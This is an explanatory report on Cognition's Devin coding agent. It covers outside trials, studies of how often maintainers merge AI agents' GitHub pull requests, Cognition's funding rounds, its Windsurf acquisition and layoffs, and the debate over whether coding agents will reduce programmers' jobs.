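Scott Logic's *Rapid development with Devin* (2025), by an engineer with more than 15 years' experience, is one of the most detailed accounts of an outside trial. The engineer wanted to turn a spreadsheet for estimating carbon emissions into an application. Given a deliberately vague request for a desktop program, Devin produced a read-only viewer. The engineer then switched to a web application, which Devin could run and inspect as it worked, and asked for the calculations first and the screens later. After seven days and about $350 of credits, the application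 had all the original calculators, two new ones and a set of automated tests.

The engineer estimated that a team of three would have needed eight to ten weeks, but no such team did the work. The engineer couldn't read every line of the code and relied on tests for much of it. Devin had repeated so much code that a clean-up, which it planned and carried out on request, removed about 60% of the project. A less experienced user might well have left the repeated code in place.

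By then, Devin also showed a confidence rating of low, medium or high with each plan. When its confidence wasn't high, it looked further into the code or asked questions. If the ratings are accurate, they directly address Answer.AI's complaint about unpredictability. Scott Logic's engineer liked the feature but did not compare the ratings with the results.

Two small trials from 2026 had conflicting results. Leāo (2026), in *Evaluating Devin as a "Virtual Full-Stack Software Engineer"*, reports three successful tasks at the software consultancy Devblock. In one, Devin built the server side of an application from a prototype of its web pages in about 15 minutes, for $29.35. In another, it took a bug report from the firm's task tracker, fixed the bug, ran tests and announced the pull request in the team's chat. The sample is very small, and Devblock was considering selling maintenance contracts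 built around Devin.

West (2026), in *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3*, found that Devin fixed two bugs and wrote one useful set of tests. Its other work included a database change that would have silently cut off stored values too long for a new column. West also gives 13.86% as Devin's current SWE-bench score, two years after the launch, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the post.

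Larger studies from 2026 use public GitHub data. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers 7,156 pull requests by five agents. Each pull request was made to a project with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and received a review or comment from someone other than its creator. Maintainers accepted 61.6% of Devin's 2,252 pull requests, the lowest share of the five. OpenAI's Codex had the highest at 77.9%, followed by Cursor at 74.5%, Claude Code at 71.9% and GitHub Copilot at 68.0%.

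The 61.6% is about four times Answer.AI's success rate, but the two figures measure different things. Users choose which jobs to give an agent, and the GitHub count excludes sessions that end without a pull request. Answer.AI's testers counted every attempt. The ranking is also uncertain because the agents worked on different tasks in different projects. Devin's record starts in December 2024, two months before Claude Code's and more than four before the others, and includes a period when the available models were weaker. The data end in August 2025.

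*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found a lower merge rate for Devin than for Claude or Codex. The odds of a merge (merged pull requests divided by unmerged ones) were about seven times as high for Claude as for Devin, and nearly four times as high for Codex. Devin's merge rate was higher in the fourth quarter than in the first. The study suggests that teams get better at writing prompts and checking an agent's code with experience, as the engineer at Liquid AI did.

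## Devin as a business, and the argument over programmers' jobs

Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. Two years later, investors valued the company at $78 billion.

### From one agent to a range of products

The $500 price put off many users, according to *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Cognition cut the entry price to $20 with Devin 2.0 in April 2025. Yuan and Chen write that the new version read the project and drafted a detailed plan, which the user could edit or approve before Devin changed any code.

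In July 2025 Cognition bought Windsurf, the maker of a code editor with AI built in. OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf, but the bid collapsed, and Google then hired Windsurf's founders as part of a technology licensing deal (Riley, 2026, *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*). In Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, Wu said that Cognition heard about the Google deal on a Friday, contacted Windsurf that evening, reached a handshake agreement on Saturday and signed at nine on Monday morning. Windsurf's core researchers and product engineers had gone to Google, but its other departments were intact, and Cognition had been slow to build its own.

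Windsurf brought more than 350 corporate customers and more than doubled Cognition's annual recurring revenue, according to Huxiu. Most of the combined company's revenue at the time of the purchase therefore came from Windsurf, so the increase doesn't show how well Devin was selling. Three weeks after the purchase, Cognition laid off 30 people. It let the roughly 200 remaining employees choose between leaving with nine months' salary and staying to work six days and at least 80 hours a week, Riley reports.

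Cognition's 2026 products need less human prompting. Devin Review, released in January, looks for bugs in pull requests. By September, customers could set Devin to start work in response to events in Slack or GitHub, without anyone opening a chat. Devin Bots followed in November. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) reports that they can oversee a software project for days or weeks and that they compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet. In one of Cognition's examples, a bot keeps an Android app's features consistent with the iPhone version's.

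### What investors paid

Cognition raised its first $21 million, and another round in April 2024, before Devin was on general sale, so those investors were backing a prototype and its founders. It raised more money in March 2025. Its three rounds in 2026 came with figures for run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate | Source |
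|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $21 million | – | – | – | Orosz |
| September 2025 | – | $10.2 billion | – | – | Huxiu |
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 | Riley |
| September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 | Cognition |
| December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 | Cognition |

Cognition's price tripled in about six months, but its revenue nearly tripled too. Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, argues that investors in a bubble usually pay more and more for each dollar of revenue, which had not happened between May and September. By December, the multiple of price to revenue had risen only slightly. It is still very high. Even with no costs, Cognition would need more than 50 years to earn back its price if revenue stopped growing, so investors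 are paying for future growth.

In a post quoted in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026), Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, asked "Why does this company need $5bn". He was probably adding the $2 billion or more then under discussion to the $3 billion Cognition had already raised in 2026. The final round was larger, and the year's total passed $6 billion, over four times the December run-rate. Part of the answer may be Cognition's heavy spending, which The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports alongside surging revenue. Devin also runs partly on other companies' models, so each extra hour of use adds to Cognition's costs as well as its revenue.

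Cognition's announcements omit the details that would settle Zitron's question: costs, profit margins, the split of revenue between Devin and Windsurf, and the period (such as a month or a quarter) used to calculate the annual run-rate. The period matters more when customers pay by usage, as Wu thinks they increasingly should, because one busy month can then raise the annual figure.

Dina adds that Nvidia both invested in the September round and uses Devin to design chips, which would make the quality of Cognition's revenue harder to judge. The claim that Nvidia invested needs checking, because Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) names Nvidia as a customer but does not include it in a long list of the round's investors.

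### Cognition's evidence that Devin works

Large companies keep buying Devin, which is some evidence that it is useful to them. In a November 2025 "performance review" of Devin, Cognition reported that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier, and that Devin solved problems four times faster.

According to the review, Devin worked best on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. At one bank, Devin took three or four hours to move each file from an old in-house system to a new one, while human engineers needed 30 to 40. It did poorly when the requirements were vague, and usually got worse if the user added instructions after it had started. Answer.AI's testers had found much the same limits ten months earlier.

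In December 2026, Cognition said that the number of Devin pull requests merged each day had risen by 95% since September. Run-rate revenue rose by about 56% over the same period, so Cognition earned roughly a fifth less for each merged pull request. Devin may have become cheaper to use, as Cognition says it has, or the pull requests may have become smaller. Cognition doesn't explain how it counts pull requests.

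In the same announcement, Cognition says that 14,000 engineers at Citi have access to Devin and credits it with cutting the bank's spending on technology vendors by 30%. It cites the transcript of Citi's third-quarter earnings call, which is better evidence than an ordinary testimonial because a bank has a legal duty not to mislead its investors. But the saving could come from many changes made at once, and Cognition gives no comparison with teams that didn't use Devin.

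An engineer at Mercor, another customer, said a productivity gain of "10 to 15 times" was a lower bound. Such estimates deserve little weight. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* cites an earlier METR experiment in which experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster.

### Merge rates on GitHub

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compares the merge rates of five coding agents. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and covers the 33,596 made to projects with at least 100 stars. Maintainers had merged 2,595 of Devin's 4,827, or 53.8%. Codex had the highest rate, at 82.6%, and Copilot the lowest, at 43.0%.

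Other studies of the same dataset give quite different rates for Devin, because they count different pull requests.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Devin's merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Devin's work in 2025, selection not described | 67% |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | 2,252 closed ones that someone else had reviewed or commented on | 61.6% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | All 4,827, including any still open | 53.8% |
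| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | 1,355 closed ones in Python projects | 37.8% |

Adjusting statistically for differences between projects raises the lowest rate to 43.0%. Human contributors to the same Python projects had about 85% of their pull requests merged.

A merge rate also depends on which jobs people assign. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 71% of Devin's documentation changes but only 43% of its bug fixes. At those rates, a team that gave Devin four bug fixes for every documentation job would merge about 49% of Devin's work, while a team with the opposite mix would merge about 65%. Some of the doubling that Cognition reported could therefore come from customers learning what to ask for.

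Devin itself also appears to have improved. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that its acceptance rate rose by an average of 0.77 percentage points a week over the 32 weeks to the summer of 2025, although the weekly figures varied widely. No other agent showed a steady rise. Easier work is unlikely to explain the improvement, because users gave Devin a larger share of new features over the same period, and maintainers accept those less often than documentation.

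The mix of tasks does not explain why Devin trailed Codex, either. Applying Codex's rate for each type of task to Devin's mix gives about 83%, almost exactly Codex's actual rate. Differences in review explain more. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments. Among pull requests that got outside attention, Codex's lead over Devin shrinks from 29 percentage points to 16, and to 12 in the 11 weeks when all five agents were active. Much of the remaining gap is in bug fixing, where Devin's acceptance rate was 45.6% and Codex's was 83.0%. Devin did slightly better than Codex at writing tests.

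### After the merge

Rejection often has little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests from the five agents and found that 228 closed without meaningful human response. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed their projects' automatic checks. Reviewers called the code wrong or incomplete in only 34.

Acceptance is weak evidence of quality for a similar reason. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6% of pull requests across all five agents had no review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, but others probably accepted it without a careful read. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a poor indicator of the quality of the resulting code.

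A better test is whether code lasts once it is in the project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) traced 644,177 lines from merged pull requests in 215 projects. Devin's code lasted longer than human code, lasted about as long, or needed changes sooner, depending on which of several reasonable methods the researchers used. A fairer comparison, between Devin's code and human code within the same project, found no difference, but only 31 projects had both, too few to detect anything but a large gap.

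The pull requests in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the only recent figures for Devin's performance at work come from Cognition and its customers.

### The fear at launch and Orosz's reply

Many programmers saw the launch as a threat to their jobs. In LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024), senior engineer Humberto Cuadra called Devin "awesome and frightening at the same time". He expected such tools to reduce demand for simpler work, like building websites and basic applications.

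Orosz thought the market explained the launch better than the technology did. Devin got stuck on six out of seven GitHub issues, made mistakes and needed help, so in practice it was an assistant. But Microsoft already sold an assistant, GitHub Copilot, to 1.3 million developers at a price a startup could hardly beat. A slightly better assistant would give customers no reason to switch, so a newcomer had to promise to replace the programmer. Orosz also noticed that Cognition did not appear to have used Devin on its own website.

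In his longer argument, Orosz pointed out that companies have been promising an end to programmers since the 1960s. The designers of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, wanted to let business people write programs without training, because programmers were expensive. COBOL became hugely popular and created a new demand for COBOL programmers. Orosz expected AI tools to follow the same pattern, most likely as improved versions of Copilot and its rivals. He doubted that "AI developers" would ever do most of the work.

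This explains why Cognition would have promised a replacement whether or not it could build one. It doesn't show that nobody could.

### What Orosz underrated

On some teams, agents now write nearly all the code. Wolff's *Engineering at AI Speed* reports that the developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use their own tools to produce 90% of the code they release. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, wrote in August, "I don’t code by hand anymore", and said that nobody Russo knew did either. Cognition had answered Orosz's complaint about its website by late 2025, when it said that Devin made about a third of the changes to its web app.

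Anthropic and Cognition sell coding agents, and Russo's acquaintances are not a random sample of programmers. Still, Orosz's forecast about who would do the work has failed in some places less than three years after he made it. He was right about Devin in March 2024, but he was wrong to predict what agents would become from a one-in-seven success rate, which was a single measurement of a fast-changing technology.

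The comparison with COBOL is also weak in one respect, because COBOL made instructions easier to write but a person still had to write every instruction, whereas an agent writes them itself. The history of programming languages is therefore a poor guide to how much code people will write. It may be a better guide to whether companies will still want programmers, which was the other half of Orosz's argument.

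In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) defends that half. Ewerlöf accepts that writing code has become much cheaper, but argues that code is a by-product of working out exactly what a system should do, and that nobody can take responsibility for software they don't understand. Ewerlöf would let people skip reading the code for a prototype or a personal tool, but not for software that a business depends on. Russo's routine fits this view, since Russo still reads the changes in each pull request before approving them.

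### More engineers or fewer

In an interview with Stripe after the Windsurf purchase, Wu called Devin a junior engineer and predicted "way more software engineers, not fewer". He expected people to stop using code as the main way to build software within two to four years. They would instead tell the computer what they wanted and make decisions about the design.

Wu's reason was the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. If software becomes cheaper, companies may order so much more of it that they need more engineers. Wu has an interest in saying this, since his customers' engineers have to agree to work with Devin.

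Whether Wu is right depends on how much more each engineer can produce and how much more software people want. If agents make each engineer ten times as productive, demand has to grow more than tenfold before employment rises. But Cognition also says that engineers spend only 20% of their time writing code. If agents took over all the coding but none of the other work, each engineer could produce only 25% more, and a modest rise in demand would keep everyone employed. For the Mercor engineer's tenfold gain, agents would have to take over most of the planning, reviewing and testing too. Cognition is trying to sell that with its newer products, Devin Review and Devin Bots, and the better they work, the more demand must grow for Wu's prediction to hold.

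His prediction is hard to test with employment figures. Yuan and Chen cite a forecast that demand for software engineers will grow by 17% between 2023 and 2033, against 4% for all occupations. The forecast is evidence that people expected a shortage of programmers, but it does not measure how agents have affected hiring since. Even a fall in programming jobs would not be enough to blame AI, because hiring also falls when interest rates rise or after companies overhire in a boom. Researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted agents at different times, and to separate beginners from experienced staff, since Cognition describes Devin's work as that of a junior engineer.

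Such a count could miss job losses behind savings like Citi's. Cognition does not specify whether the bank cut its spending on software licences or on contract programmers. If it was programmers, the work was lost at other companies, perhaps in other countries, and Citi's own headcount would not show it. Even then, agents might not be the whole cause. Yuan and Chen cite a survey in which 70% of companies had brought outsourced software work back in-house between 2019 and 2024, mostly before anyone could buy Devin.
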